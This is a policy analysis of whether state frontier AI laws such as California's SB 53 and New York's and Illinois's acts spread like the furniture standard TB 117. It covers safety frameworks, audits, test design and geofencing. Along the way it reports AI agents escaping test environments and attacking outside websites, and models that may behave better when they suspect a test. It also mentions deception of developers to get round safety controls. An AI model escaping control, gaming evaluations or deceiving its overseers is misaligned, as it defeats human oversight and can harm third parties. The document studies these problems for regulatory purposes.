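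Companies responded differently to the California Consumer Privacy Act. Microsoft said in 2019 that it would extend the law's main rights to customers throughout the United States. Mozilla let Firefox users everywhere delete the data it had collected about how they used the browser. Facebook, by contrast, gave businesses a setting called Limited Data Use that restricted how it processed data about people in California. Many other companies put a separate section for California residents in their privacy policies.

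The cost of complying may explain the difference. Microsoft had already built tools for European privacy law and offered similar rights to its customers worldwide, so adding the other 49 states probably cost it little. Facebook earned most of its money from advertising based on personal data, so limiting its use of that data nationwide could have cost it much more. Three companies are too few to test this explanation, but they show that one company may apply a state's law nationwide while another applies it only in that state.

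Privacy rules also spread by legislation. By 2025 about twenty states had followed California in passing general privacy laws, though most resembled Virginia's 2021 law more than California's.

### The cases compared

| Rule | Divisibility | Route of spread | Result in other states |
|---|---|---|---|
| TB 117 (furniture) | Low for most makers | Market choice | Most couches treated, and nearly all by 2005–2010 |
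| Proposition 65 (warnings) | Low for packaged goods, high online | Market choice | Labels common on some goods, extent unmeasured |
| Composite wood | Fairly low | Market choice, then federal law | National limits since 2018 |
| Car emissions | Moderate | Mostly law, with some bargaining and market choice | Same standards in some states, possible leakage to the rest |
| Privacy rights | High | Some companies' choice, and other states' own laws | Depends on the company and the state |
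| Cigarettes | High | Law, state by state | Old version at first, safer version nationwide later |
| Proposition 12 (pork) | High | Very little | Ordinary pork still on sale |

TB 117 belongs with Proposition 65 and the early years of the wood panel rule. In all three, complying added little to the cost of each item, and the maker often didn't know where it would end up. Cigarette companies and meat packers could track where their products went, and they kept a second version. Knowing the destination lets a company split its market when complying everywhere would be expensive, but companies don't always do so. Microsoft knew where its customers lived and still chose one policy for the country.

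Frontier AI has features of both the standards that spread and those that did not. A change made at deployment could stay in California, much as banded cigarette paper stayed in New York. It is more plausible that a change to the main training run would spread nationally, as California's furniture standard did.

The table can't show how often state standards spread, because researchers and lawyers tend to study rules that spread widely or end up in court. A rule that companies quietly confine to one state attracts less attention. Even the change to New York cigarettes might have been mistaken for a national one if Connolly and colleagues hadn't bought packs in other states. A fairer estimate would require taking a random sample of the product standards California adopted in, for example, the 1990s, and testing the same products in shops in other states.

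## The text of state frontier AI laws: how far they resemble a product standard

TB 117 changed sofas in other states because most furniture makers could not pass its test without changing the foam. A state AI law could have the same effect only if it made developers change their models. California, New York and Illinois have passed laws on frontier AI, but these mostly require developers to publish documents, report serious incidents and follow their own safety plans. No state has yet set a safety level that a model must reach before a company may sell it.

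### One template in three states

California's law is the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53 (Senate Bill 53). Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. AGORA, an online archive of AI legislation, has the full text under the title *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025).

SB 53 covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a total that includes any later fine-tuning by the developer. Its heaviest duties apply to "large frontier developers", companies that train such models and, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue the previous year.

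The law addresses catastrophic risk, which it defines narrowly. The risk must be of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or does more than $1 billion in property damage, so bad medical advice to one patient would not count. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight; or by escaping the control of its developer or user.

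A large developer has five main duties under SB 53:

- Publish a frontier AI framework, which is an account of how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and comply with it.
- Publish a transparency report with each new or substantially modified model, summarizing the risk assessments, their results and the role of any outside evaluators.
- Send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models inside the company, normally every three months.
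- Report critical safety incidents to the same office within 15 days, and tell the appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury.
- Make no materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk or about whether it is following its framework.

The third duty applies to models the company has not released, so it partly covers the gap that a rule on sales alone would leave. But the summaries are confidential, and the law doesn't limit what a company may do with a model internally.

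When Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025, she objected that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity" and said that the legislature had agreed to changes. She signed those changes on 27 March 2026, and they bring the act into line with California's SB 53, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). The amended text, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, repeats many of SB 53's definitions and duties almost word for word. From January 2027, developers must report incidents within 72 hours, and large ones must register with an office in the state's Department of Financial Services and pay a share of its costs.

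Governor JB Pritzker signed Illinois's version, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, on 6 July 2026 (Dougherty, 2026). The act uses the same thresholds for computing power and revenue, and also has a 72-hour deadline. Its main addition is a yearly independent audit of each large developer, starting in 2028.

Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) argues that the California, New York and Illinois laws have created a "de facto national compliance standard", because developers will operate their models in those states and nationwide. Dougherty reports lawmakers' estimate that the three states make up roughly 40 percent of the US AI market. However, much of the spread of California's requirements is de jure, because New York and Illinois wrote them into their own laws. The three states' market share helps explain why a developer would not leave them,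 but it does not explain what the developer would do in the other 47 states.

A company that wants one procedure for all three states will have to follow the strictest version of each duty. It will have to report incidents within 72 hours, as New York and Illinois require, and undergo the audit that only Illinois requires. If a national practice emerges, some of it may therefore come from Illinois, which has a much smaller market than California.

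### The laws beside TB 117

| | TB 117 | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois act |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Sale for use in California | Training a model above the compute threshold, with further duties on release | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | As in California, plus registration for development or use in Illinois |
| What the rule regulates | Filling and fabric | The developer's conduct | The developer's conduct | The developer's conduct |
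| Test | Flame and cigarette tests set by the state | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer | Chosen by the developer, with a yearly audit of compliance |
| Pass mark | Set by the state, such as 6 inches of char | None from the state | None from the state | None from the state |
| Enforcer | A bureau that tested furniture from shops | Attorney general | Attorney general, and a financial services office for registration | Attorney general, and the emergency management agency for registration |
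| Revision | The bureau, by regulation | Legislature, with yearly advice on definitions | Legislature, though the office can add reporting rules | Legislature, with yearly advice from the agency |

#### Trigger

TB 117 applied when someone sold furniture for use in California, so a maker could comply by making a separate sofa for California. SB 53 applies to a company that has trained, or started to train, a large enough model. Its duties don't mention where the training takes place or where the customers live. New York's act covers only models "developed, deployed, or operating in whole or in part" in the state, but a model that anyone can use over the internet would nearly always qualify.

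A developer cannot satisfy SB 53 with a separate framework for Californians, because the framework has to cover the company's frontier models and appear on its website. The developer could still limit some measures the framework describes, such as a filter, to users in California.

The compute threshold determines which companies have any of these duties, and it is hard to set well. The Center for Data Innovation's *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too* (2026) warns that too broad a definition would burden relatively harmless models. California's legislators also saw the danger of too narrow a definition, writing in SB 53's findings that models from smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose catastrophic risks in future and may need further legislation.

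CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state bills with rules abroad, says that disagreements over definitions and scope have been significant obstacles to past legislation. New York and Illinois avoided much of this problem by using California's definitions.

#### Test and pass mark

SB 53 requires a large developer to describe how it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities and how it assesses its models against them. The company chooses the thresholds and the tests, but once it has published them it must comply with them, and it can face a penalty if it doesn't.

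The company can also change the pass mark. Suppose its framework rules out releasing any model that gives usable help on five or more of 500 requests about biological weapons, and a new model helps on 12. The company could retrain the model or keep it off the market. It could also raise the limit to 15, as long as it publishes the new framework and a justification within 30 days. Critics would probably notice, which might deter the company. But SB 53 does not require the state to approve the change, whereas under TB 117 a maker whose foam failed the test could not raise the char limit itself.

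A developer could comply with SB 53 and still release a dangerous model, if it described the risks honestly and its framework allowed the release. California's Legislative Analyst's Office, which advises state lawmakers, similarly describes the state's frontier requirements as largely about public reporting. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, describes the laws in California, New York and Illinois as covering transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. Moses (2026), who favors stricter rules, observes in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview* that nothing sets "a substantive standard" for a model to meet before release.

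#### Enforcer

Only the attorney general can sue for penalties under SB 53, and the maximum is $1 million per violation. New York and Illinois allow up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. For a company at the revenue threshold for a large developer, $1 million is 0.2 percent of a year's revenue. That amount would be negligible for the largest developers, although a public lawsuit over safety could cost them more in lost customers.

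The California furniture bureau could take a sofa from a shop, test it and stop its sale. SB 53 gives no state agency a similar right to examine a model. Officials depend on what the developer publishes, on incident reports and on employees who come forward. The law protects those employees from retaliation if they work on these risks.

The New York and Illinois laws come closest to a condition of sale. Both bar a large developer from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless it has a current disclosure statement. The statement covers the company's owners, addresses and contact details, not how the model performs. The specific penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, on top of any fees owed.

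#### Revision

The furniture bureau could change TB 117 by regulation but left the flame test in place for 38 years. Under SB 53, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year, from January 2027, whether to update the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. It must consider, among other things, whether a company can tell before training that the law will cover it, and whether outsiders can verify this. The department can only advise, so changing the definitions requires a new law.

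*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), whose principles shaped SB 53, warned that early policy choices can be hard to reverse. A yearly review should help correct an outdated compute threshold. It is less likely to reveal whether publishing frameworks makes models safer, because its recommendations concern only the three definitions.

### Auditors without a duty to hire them

In September 2026 Newsom signed two more laws that prepare for outside checks on AI but don't require any developer to have one.

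Senate Bill 813 (SB 813) concerns "independent verification organizations", which are auditors that the state recognizes as experts in assessing AI risks. By January 2028, the state's Government Operations Agency must set out how an organization qualifies and how it can lose its status. The agency must also convene working groups that include safety experts and engineers from competing AI companies. Under the final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), no company has to hire one of these organizations or have an audit to offer a model in California. Companies do have a modest incentive to get one, because if someone later sues over harm from a model, the court can treat an audit under the state's standards as relevant but not conclusive evidence.

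Assembly Bill 1405 (AB 1405) regulates AI auditors. According to the official digest in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), the state must set up a public registry of auditors by January 2029, and from then on only registered auditors may audit compliance with state AI law. They must have no financial ties that would compromise their independence, and the public can report misconduct.

MLex (2026), a news service that covers regulation, reported that OpenAI and Anthropic supported both laws but would prefer a federal standard for audits. The trade group BSA objected that California was creating an auditing system while national and international AI standards were still developing. Justine Gluck, a policy analyst at the Future of Privacy Forum, told MLex that she expects other states to follow California and that more audit requirements are likely.

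The objection has some merit, because an auditor needs something to check a company against. But California would also need qualified assessors before it could enforce a product standard, and training them will take time. TB 117 was easier to introduce in this respect, since any competent laboratory could run its test, which involved hanging a strip of foam over a burner.

### The November 2026 recommendations

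California may be moving toward an actual safety standard. On 18 September 2026, Governor Newsom ordered state agencies to propose stronger rules (Kuang, 2026, *Newsom orders California agencies to draft new AI safety rules*). The order came after several AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) from OpenAI and Anthropic had broken out of their test environments, reached the open internet and attacked other organizations' websites. Some of the order's ideas came from SB 1047, a 2024 bill that Newsom vetoed. It would have required safety testing, yearly outside audits and a way to shut down the most powerful models.

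The agencies' recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) lists these proposals:

- The state would set baseline standards for all AI companies, and independent testers would check models during training, development and deployment.
- Companies would report more kinds of safety incident and have verified plans for shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency.
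- The state could cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

The first proposal would close the two largest gaps between SB 53 and TB 117, because the state would set the requirement and someone other than the developer would do the testing. It could also make the rule more likely to spread if the standards applied to the main training run as well as deployment. Its effect depends largely on details the state has not yet settled, especially whether the standards would include a score or only describe good practice.

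A shutdown order might have effects beyond California, depending on the kind of danger. If the danger came from people using the model, the developer could block users in the state and keep serving everyone else. If the model had escaped the developer's control, blocking Californian users would do little, and the developer would have to stop every copy it could reach.

The cap on self-improvement would regulate research, which is easier to move than customers. If the cap covered only work done in California, a company could move that work to Nevada. If it covered any company that offers models to Californians, moving the work would not avoid the cap, but California would be regulating research in other states. Either way, the cap would regulate how companies develop models, so it would resemble a factory regulation more than a product standard like TB 117.

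None of these proposals had become law by early December. Kuang reported in September that they could form the basis of a special session of the legislature. The next governor, Xavier Becerra, takes office in January 2027. Moses notes that California bills usually take effect the January after they pass, so a law passed in 2027 would normally start in 2028. An urgency clause, which needs a two-thirds vote, would let it take effect sooner. Moses expects some version of the shutdown power to pass, but thinks AI companies will tend to oppose it.

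### What a flame test for a model would need

If California sets a baseline standard, it will need a test of whether a model meets it. An AI equivalent of TB 117's 12-second flame test would need a stable object to test, a procedure that gives the same answer in different laboratories, and evidence that the result predicts how the model behaves in use. TB 117 had a stable object and a detailed procedure, but its results did not predict how a sofa would burn.

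#### A stable object

The foam in a finished sofa changes little in a year, but a developer can retrain an AI model after release, change its filters or connect it to new tools. The product people use may therefore differ from the one a laboratory tested months earlier. If the developer publishes the model's parameters, anyone who downloads them can alter it too.

The state laws partly address this problem by requiring a new transparency report for a "substantially modified" model. But under SB 53, each developer decides what counts as substantial and explains how it decides in its own framework. A product test would need a common rule, perhaps based on how much further training a model had or what new tools it could use.

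It would also need to specify how much of the product to test. The incidents that led to Newsom's order involved agents with tools to run programs and reach other computers. A test that only asked the underlying model written questions could miss what the model can do with those tools, just as a test of bare foam missed the effect of the fabric.

#### A repeatable procedure

TB 117 specified which gas laboratories had to burn. Under SB 813, by contrast, each organization that applies for state recognition proposes its own benchmarks, metrics and methods. Two recognized organizations could therefore test the same model differently and reach different conclusions. This flexibility is useful while researchers are still working out which tests are best, but it would be a problem if passing were a condition of sale.

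Even an identical test can give different results, because a model's answers usually contain some randomness. Take the imaginary rule that a model passes if it gives usable help on fewer than five of 500 dangerous requests. Suppose a model has a 0.8 percent chance of helping with each request, so that it helps with four on average. If the answers are independent, it would pass about 63 percent of the time. A developer could repeat the test until the model passed.

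A longer test reduces the problem. With 5,000 requests and a limit of fewer than 50, the same model would pass about 93 percent of the time. TB 117 had a similar safeguard on a smaller scale. A laboratory burned five strips and tested another five if one failed.

Repeatability also conflicts with secrecy. If the state published the 500 requests, every laboratory could use them, but developers could train their models to refuse those particular requests. Keeping them secret would make the result harder to game, but also harder for outsiders to check. As a compromise, the state could publish the method and some examples, and have a trusted body write new requests for each test.

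#### Evidence that the test predicts behaviour in use

A good score on single requests may be a poor guide to what a determined person can get from a model. In the example above, the model helps with 0.8 percent of dangerous requests, so someone who tried 200 times would have about an 80 percent chance of getting at least one usable answer if each attempt were independent and nobody blocked the account. In practice, attempts are not fully independent, and a developer may notice the pattern and block the account. A regulator would still need to know how scores relate to repeated attempts before choosing a pass mark.

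Unlike furniture, a model may be able to tell that it is being tested. Developers and outside testers have reported models writing, partway through a test, that they suspected it was one. A model that behaves better when it suspects a test could pass in the laboratory and act differently with customers. Writing this doesn't prove that a model changed its behaviour, since it might have behaved the same way anyway. Testers could check by comparing how the model behaves on obvious tests and on tasks that closely resemble ordinary use.

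Under SB 53, a model's deception of its developer to get around safety controls can count as a critical safety incident, unless it occurs in a test designed to provoke that behaviour. This exception is reasonable for incident reports, because developers should be free to run difficult tests. A product standard would also need to establish whether good behaviour in a test carries over to ordinary use.

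The escapes in 2026 are some evidence that developers cannot always predict what their models will do. According to MLex, OpenAI said publicly that its agents had got around safeguards during cybersecurity testing and entered outside computer systems, which it called a "warning shot". These cases also show that testing can itself be dangerous, so a laboratory would need strong containment before examining a powerful agent. They don't show how often a model that passes a given test goes on to cause harm, which is the figure a regulator would most need.

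The disclosure laws could eventually help show whether models with better risk assessment results cause fewer incidents. Developers have to publish summaries of their risk assessments when they release a model and report serious incidents afterwards, so officials could compare the two. For now, though, the definition of a critical safety incident is too narrow to provide many cases. Apart from some kinds of deception, it generally requires death, injury or actual harm from a catastrophic risk. An agent that broke into a company's computers without hurting anyone might not count, which is probably why Newsom asked for the definition to cover more cases in which developers lose control of a model.

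Outside researchers would have a harder time, because the incident reports are confidential. California's Office of Emergency Services will publish only anonymous, combined figures each year, so researchers could not match an incident to the model involved. They would need access to the records or a study by the agency.

### Can audits of process stand in for a product test?

Supporters of the current laws can reply that a state doesn't need a product test if it can check how a company manages risk. An auditor can ask whether the company tested its model before release, whether someone with authority reviewed the results, and whether the company followed its framework. These questions still apply after the model changes, while a fixed set of test requests may soon be out of date.

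*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace report on putting SB 53 into practice, makes the fullest case for this approach. Singer and colleagues argue that acting too early could lock in ineffective rules, while waiting could leave people exposed to serious risks. Companies have much of the expertise, so under SB 53 they design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence for them, and the government checks their claims. Singer and colleagues also see the law as a way to gather evidence for later rules. Some contributors to the report have since joined Anthropic, OpenAI or California's Office of Emergency Services, and so are now part of the system it describes.

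The failure of TB 117 partly supports this argument. A state that wrote a weak AI test into law today could repeat California's mistake, and developers would have a reason to improve their scores even if safety suffered.

Under Illinois's law, the auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with the framework and transparency requirements, describes any material departures from them, and assesses the company's internal controls. The auditor must have access to unredacted documents, and the company can't make payment depend on the result. Such an audit could well catch a developer that ignored its own limits, but it would not catch one whose limits were too loose, because the law doesn't give the auditor any other limit to apply.

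Process audits also leave open whether the company's tests predict a model's behaviour. If a model behaves well only when a prompt looks like a test, an auditor who checks that the company ran the test and recorded the score correctly will find nothing wrong.

For now, process audits are probably the better choice for most risks, because nobody has shown what test score means a model is safe enough to sell. The audits would be stronger if the state set a few minimum requirements that companies could not change on their own, such as outside testing before release and a ban on releasing any model that a company's own assessment finds to be over the company's limit. Illinois's audits, which don't begin until 2028, will give the first evidence of how well this approach works.

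The effect of audits on other states would be less like that of TB 117. An auditor examines the company's procedures as a whole, and Illinois requires the developer to publish a summary and a redacted report, so people in other states can read the findings. Whether they also get a safer model depends on what the company changes after the audit and whether it makes that change for all customers.

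## Company conduct: one AI model for every place, or different ones

AI companies have mostly written one set of safety procedures for all their customers, but have changed or withheld products in particular places. No large developer has announced a separate frontier model for California. This is weak evidence that California's law has spread, because a separate model would not help a company comply with SB 53. Companies' responses to European law and other state laws are better evidence, since some of those laws did give companies a reason to offer different versions in different places.

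### Frameworks for California and Europe

Anthropic published its Frontier Compliance Framework on 19 December 2025, and was the first major developer to explain how it would comply with SB 53, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Reveals California AI Safety Law Compliance Plan* (2025). It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a separate, voluntary document describing what it thinks best practice should be, even where that differs from the law.

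OpenAI (2026) made the same split on 28 May, when it announced a governance framework to accompany its voluntary Preparedness Framework. Google instead updated its existing framework in April 2026. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post from the research organisation GovAI, tentatively welcomed the lack of a separate compliance document.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* is both the company's framework under California's SB 53 and its public summary for the EU's code of practice, a voluntary code that developers of general-purpose models can use to show they comply with the AI Act. Some clauses apply only in Europe. For models covered by the AI Act, OpenAI decides every six months whether to update its report on its most capable models, and an Irish subsidiary is responsible for compliance. No clause gives Californians a protection that people in other states lack.

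OpenAI was willing to write regional clauses, so the lack of one for California suggests it saw no advantage in treating the state differently from the rest of the country. But a framework that covered only Californians would not have satisfied SB 53. OpenAI can choose whether to apply the framework's safeguards, such as filters and refusals, to customers in other states.

Most large American developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon, signed the EU code in the summer of 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the AI Act. A company that doesn't sign must still comply with the Act, but has to show that it does so in some other way.

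In August 2025, OpenAI asked Governor Newsom to treat companies that had signed the European code as compliant with California's requirements, as PYMNTS's *OpenAI Wants California to Take the Lead in Setting a National Standard* (2025) reported. SB 53 contains no such provision, but OpenAI still avoided some duplicate work by writing one document for both the code and the law.

OpenAI has also encouraged other states to copy California. Chris Lehane, its head of global affairs, wrote in *The US is advancing AI safety through state and federal action* (2026) that states can "create a de facto national standard" by passing laws that mirror one another. This would be de jure spread, since each state would make the requirement binding. Still, his argument shows that OpenAI values uniform rules enough to support more state legislation, provided the states keep to the same core duties.

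### Did the law change what companies do?

Publishing a framework was common practice among the largest developers before California required it. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, counted twelve developers with published policies by March 2025, six months before Newsom signed SB 53. METR dates the first policy to September 2023. In a finding quoted in *OmniCompliance-100K* (2026), a dataset of legal rules and examples, the legislature wrote that the major developers had "already voluntarily established" frameworks as a best practice, but that not all of them reported consistently or in enough detail.

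xAI changed very little to meet the new law. xAI (2025) dated its framework 30 December, two days before SB 53 took effect, and added a statement that it complied. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, compared it with the version from August. Of the 43 commitments in the August text, xAI had materially changed four, and it had added five new ones.

Compliance with SB 53 was easy partly because of how legislators changed the bill. According to CSIS, they added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the bill passed. That duty would have gone well beyond common practice, and most large developers could already meet the requirements that remained. TB 117, by contrast, led furniture makers to add a chemical to foam when they had little other reason to do so.

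Meta is better evidence that regulation can change conduct, because it was more reluctant. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Policy Engagement on AI Safety Regulations* (2025), Meta lobbied against California's earlier bill, SB 1047, and opposed New York's RAISE Act through several affiliated groups. Yet its 2026 framework contains 57 commitments that Zhu could not find in the previous version, more than any other revision in the study. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* includes a plan to give authorities summaries of the risks from models it uses internally, which closely resembles a duty in SB 53. Meta may also have expanded its framework because it was building more powerful models by then.

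#### A marker of European influence

The risks named in the EU code include harmful manipulation, such as using AI to run influence operations or interfere with elections. SB 53 and the state laws modelled on it don't list this risk, which helps to separate Europe's influence from California's. If a framework that also covers American users includes it, California's law is unlikely to be the reason.

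Harmful manipulation now appears in several companies' frameworks. Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) had thresholds for weapons, cyberattacks and advanced autonomy, and the 2026 version adds loss of control and harmful manipulation. Anthropic introduced early-stage risk levels for manipulation in March 2026. OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion in its voluntary framework in April 2025, but manipulation is one of the four risks in its governance framework. xAI (2026) added the category in June and credited the EU code for the term.

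The timing isn't conclusive. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that several developers added sections on manipulation in 2025, but some may already have been worried about it. The new sections can be thin. OpenAI calls its approach to manipulation "exploratory" and expects to rely more on monitoring after release than on tests before it. European law has probably influenced what American companies write about risk, but the new sections don't show that the companies have changed a model.

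#### Weaker commitments

A legal minimum can also give companies a reason to do less. Microsoft used to promise to discuss improvements to its framework every six months. In 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, saying in its change log that it was aligning its updates with "regulatory obligations". Furniture makers similarly added only as much flame retardant as the test required.

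xAI provides a clearer case of a company changing its own pass mark. In December 2025 its criteria for releasing a model included answering fewer than one in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry, and lying less than half the time on a test of honesty under pressure. The June 2026 framework gives neither figure. xAI now judges whether each risk is "acceptable", with a margin of safety.

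Zhu found 44 material changes in xAI's June revision and no published explanation of them, although SB 53 requires large developers to justify a material modification. It is unclear whether this breaks the law, partly because the law does not define "material modification".

Zhu traced 306 material changes to existing commitments across seven developers and judged that 75 percent weakened the commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. For the companies that published an account of their revisions, the figure was 78 percent in revisions completed before SB 53 took effect and 72 percent in revisions completed after. The difference is too small to show that the law had an effect, since there were only three revisions before it and five after.

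The 75 percent figure also leaves out 173 new commitments, and it counts a minor wording change the same as a major retreat. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, helped classify the changes, and no second person classified them independently, so the exact percentage is uncertain. Anyone can still check the individual examples against the published frameworks.

Anthropic had argued that SB 53 would keep companies from quietly abandoning their commitments as competition increased. Separating voluntary policies from compliance documents limits that protection. In 2026 Anthropic dropped a commitment to pause training whenever a model's abilities outpaced the company's security measures, and promised instead to delay development if necessary while it has a clear lead over competitors. It announced the change openly. But the original commitment was in its voluntary policy, and SB 53's duty to follow a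 published framework probably applied only to the compliance document.

### Products that differ by place

Companies have been much more willing to vary what users can do, often by geofencing, which means changing or blocking a service based on the user's location.

| Date | Company | What it did | Law at issue |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2022 | Meta | Switched off face filters in Texas and Illinois | State laws on biometric data |
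| March 2023 | OpenAI | Blocked ChatGPT in Italy for about four weeks | EU data protection law |
| May 2023 | Google | Opened its Bard chatbot to some 180 countries and territories, but not to the EU until July | EU data protection law |
| June 2024 | Apple | Said it would hold back its Apple Intelligence features in the EU, where they reached iPhones in spring 2025 | EU competition rules for digital platforms |
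| July 2024 | Meta | Said it would withhold its next Llama models that handle images as well as text from the EU | EU data protection law |
| August 2025 | Slingshot AI | Stopped offering its therapy chatbot, Ash, in Illinois | State ban on AI therapy |
| January 2026 | X | Blocked Grok from generating images of real people in revealing clothing where this is illegal | Laws on sexualised images |

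None of these laws covered frontier safety, so the cases are better evidence of how easily companies can split a service than of how they would respond to a safety standard. Companies also have reasons to blame regulation for a delay. Apple, for example, was in a dispute with the European Commission over the competition rules at the time, and its new features launched in only one language.

A company can sometimes comply with a regional rule without training a regional model. Before ChatGPT returned to Italy, OpenAI added more information about privacy, an age check for Italian users and a form that Europeans could use to object to their data being used in training, but it didn't have to train an Italian version.

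X's handling of Grok, xAI's chatbot, shows that a company can apply one restriction worldwide and a similar one only where the law requires it. In January 2026, after an outcry over sexualised images, X stopped all users worldwide from using the Grok account to edit photographs of real people into revealing clothing. In the same announcement, it said it would block the generation of such images only where the law prohibited them. X could have limited both restrictions by location, or neither. Public anger probably made it hard to keep allowing the edits anywhere.

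Governments can also make companies treat users differently. CSIS reports that on 12 June 2026 the US government used export controls to block people who were not US citizens from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models. Citizenship is harder for a company to check than location, because an internet address doesn't reveal a user's citizenship. A state rule that applied to everyone in California would be easier to implement.

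### Which rules apply everywhere

So far, companies have tended to apply rules about security and company process everywhere, and have been more willing to confine rules about outputs and features to one place. This fits the cost model, in which a company makes two versions when a second version costs less than applying the rule everywhere.

Security is probably the hardest practice to vary by state. A thief who copies a model's parameters from a data centre in Nevada has the same model as one who copies them in California. When Google raised its recommended security level in April 2026, adding background checks and measures against insiders, it had no sensible way to protect only the copies serving one state. Splitting company processes by state would mostly add cost, since a developer would need one team for incidents in California and another for the rest of the country.

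Developers already give different users different outputs and features. Meta tests new models on a limited percentage of its users before a wider release. xAI's June 2026 framework allows the company to offer businesses features that it does not offer consumers. A company with systems for this can add location as another condition at little cost.

There is much less evidence about rules on training. Meta's decision on Llama is probably the closest case, because the dispute was over using Europeans' data to train its models. Meta withheld the model from Europe and continued to offer a text-only version there, rather than training a separate European model or changing the model for everyone. This is the other choice in the cost model, leaving the market. Leaving cost Meta relatively little because it gave the model away and so lost few direct sales.

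Leaving California would be much more expensive for a developer that sells subscriptions. It is reasonable to predict that such a developer would instead train one compliant model for the whole country, but this prediction still rests mainly on the cost of a second training run. No state has yet tested it by passing a rule that a frontier developer could meet only by changing its main training.

### Models used only inside the company

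A condition of sale would not cover models that a developer uses only internally, for example to find security flaws or help train the next model. A furniture maker had no similar use for a sofa that failed TB 117. If a state barred the sale of a model that failed its test, the developer might still use it internally, where the state could see less of what the model did.

Developers can also release a model to a few selected users, as Anthropic did with Mythos in April 2026. According to CSIS, the model could reportedly find thousands of software vulnerabilities across major operating systems without human direction. A condition of sale would need to specify whether such a release counts as a sale. Otherwise, a developer could serve governments and large companies for months before the model had to meet the standard.

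The published frameworks cover internal use unevenly. OpenAI applies its governance framework to released models, and to internal models only "in some cases", for risks that involve getting around oversight. Meta regularly assesses catastrophic risks from internal use, but gives authorities a summary "as appropriate". SB 53 requires large developers to send the state regular summaries of these risks, even if their public frameworks include little about internal use.

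### Models that anyone can download

Geofencing is nearly impossible to enforce for models with open weights, meaning parameters that anyone can download. Meta had said it would withhold some Llama models from Europe, and when it released them in September 2024, the licence gave no rights to people living in the EU or companies based there. The licence was a legal barrier for businesses that feared a lawsuit, but it could not prevent someone in Paris from downloading a copy from another site.

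A developer that made an open model comply with California's standard would give people in Ohio the compliant version too, because everyone downloads the same file. But users can retrain the model to remove its refusals, and the developer cannot recall the copies they have downloaded. Leaving dangerous knowledge out of the training data would be harder to undo than teaching the model to refuse, though a determined user could try to restore that knowledge with further training.

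Fewer American companies may now face this choice. Meta was the leading US developer of open models, but it did not publish the weights of Muse Spark, which it released in 2026. *Life After Llama*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, describes this as a loss for developers who had built on Meta's models. Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot still publish many of the strongest open models, and California has much less power over them.

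### Developers abroad or willing to move

OpenAI told Newsom in its August 2025 letter that Chinese companies were "unlikely to abide by US state laws" and would gain if their American competitors had to comply. The argument is strongest for open models, because a Chinese developer can publish a model without having an office, a bank account or a paying customer in California. The argument is weaker for a company that sells subscriptions to Californians, because the state could seek to stop those sales, much as the furniture bureau could stop the sale of an imported sofa. California could also regulate American companies that run Chinese models on their own servers, though SB 53 puts its duties on the company that trained the model.

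OpenAI was also asking for lighter requirements, so it had an interest in making this argument. Some foreign developers follow safety rules that nobody can force on them. Naver, a South Korean company, for example, was one of the twelve with a published policy before any US state required one.

An American company that kept customers in California could not escape a condition of sale by moving its offices or computers out of the state. xAI trains its models in Memphis, Tennessee, but told users that its December 2025 framework complied with California law.

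### The leverage of headquarters

OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all based in California, which gives the state a source of power over them that it lacked over most furniture makers. Under TB 117, the state could take a sofa from a shop in Los Angeles, but it had no authority over a factory in North Carolina. Its officials can more easily demand documents from a local AI company, question its executives and protect employees who report a danger. This matters most for internal models, because the state can look for evidence about them even if no customer has used them.

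California has already used this kind of leverage. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and needed the attorneys general of California and Delaware not to oppose its restructuring. In October 2025 California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, said he would not object, after OpenAI made commitments on safety and agreed to stay in the state. Bonta's authority came from his role in protecting charitable assets, so he couldn't do the same with an ordinary company. But the commitments concern how OpenAI is run, so they can affect models used or sold anywhere.

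California is also a customer. Newsom signed an order in spring 2026 that will require companies seeking state contracts to explain their policies on illegal content, bias and civil rights. People working in tech policy told Axios that the order might have little legal force but would still influence companies, because they all want to do business with California. The state has this leverage wherever a company is based, although a company could write a special policy for its government contracts and leave its other products unchanged.

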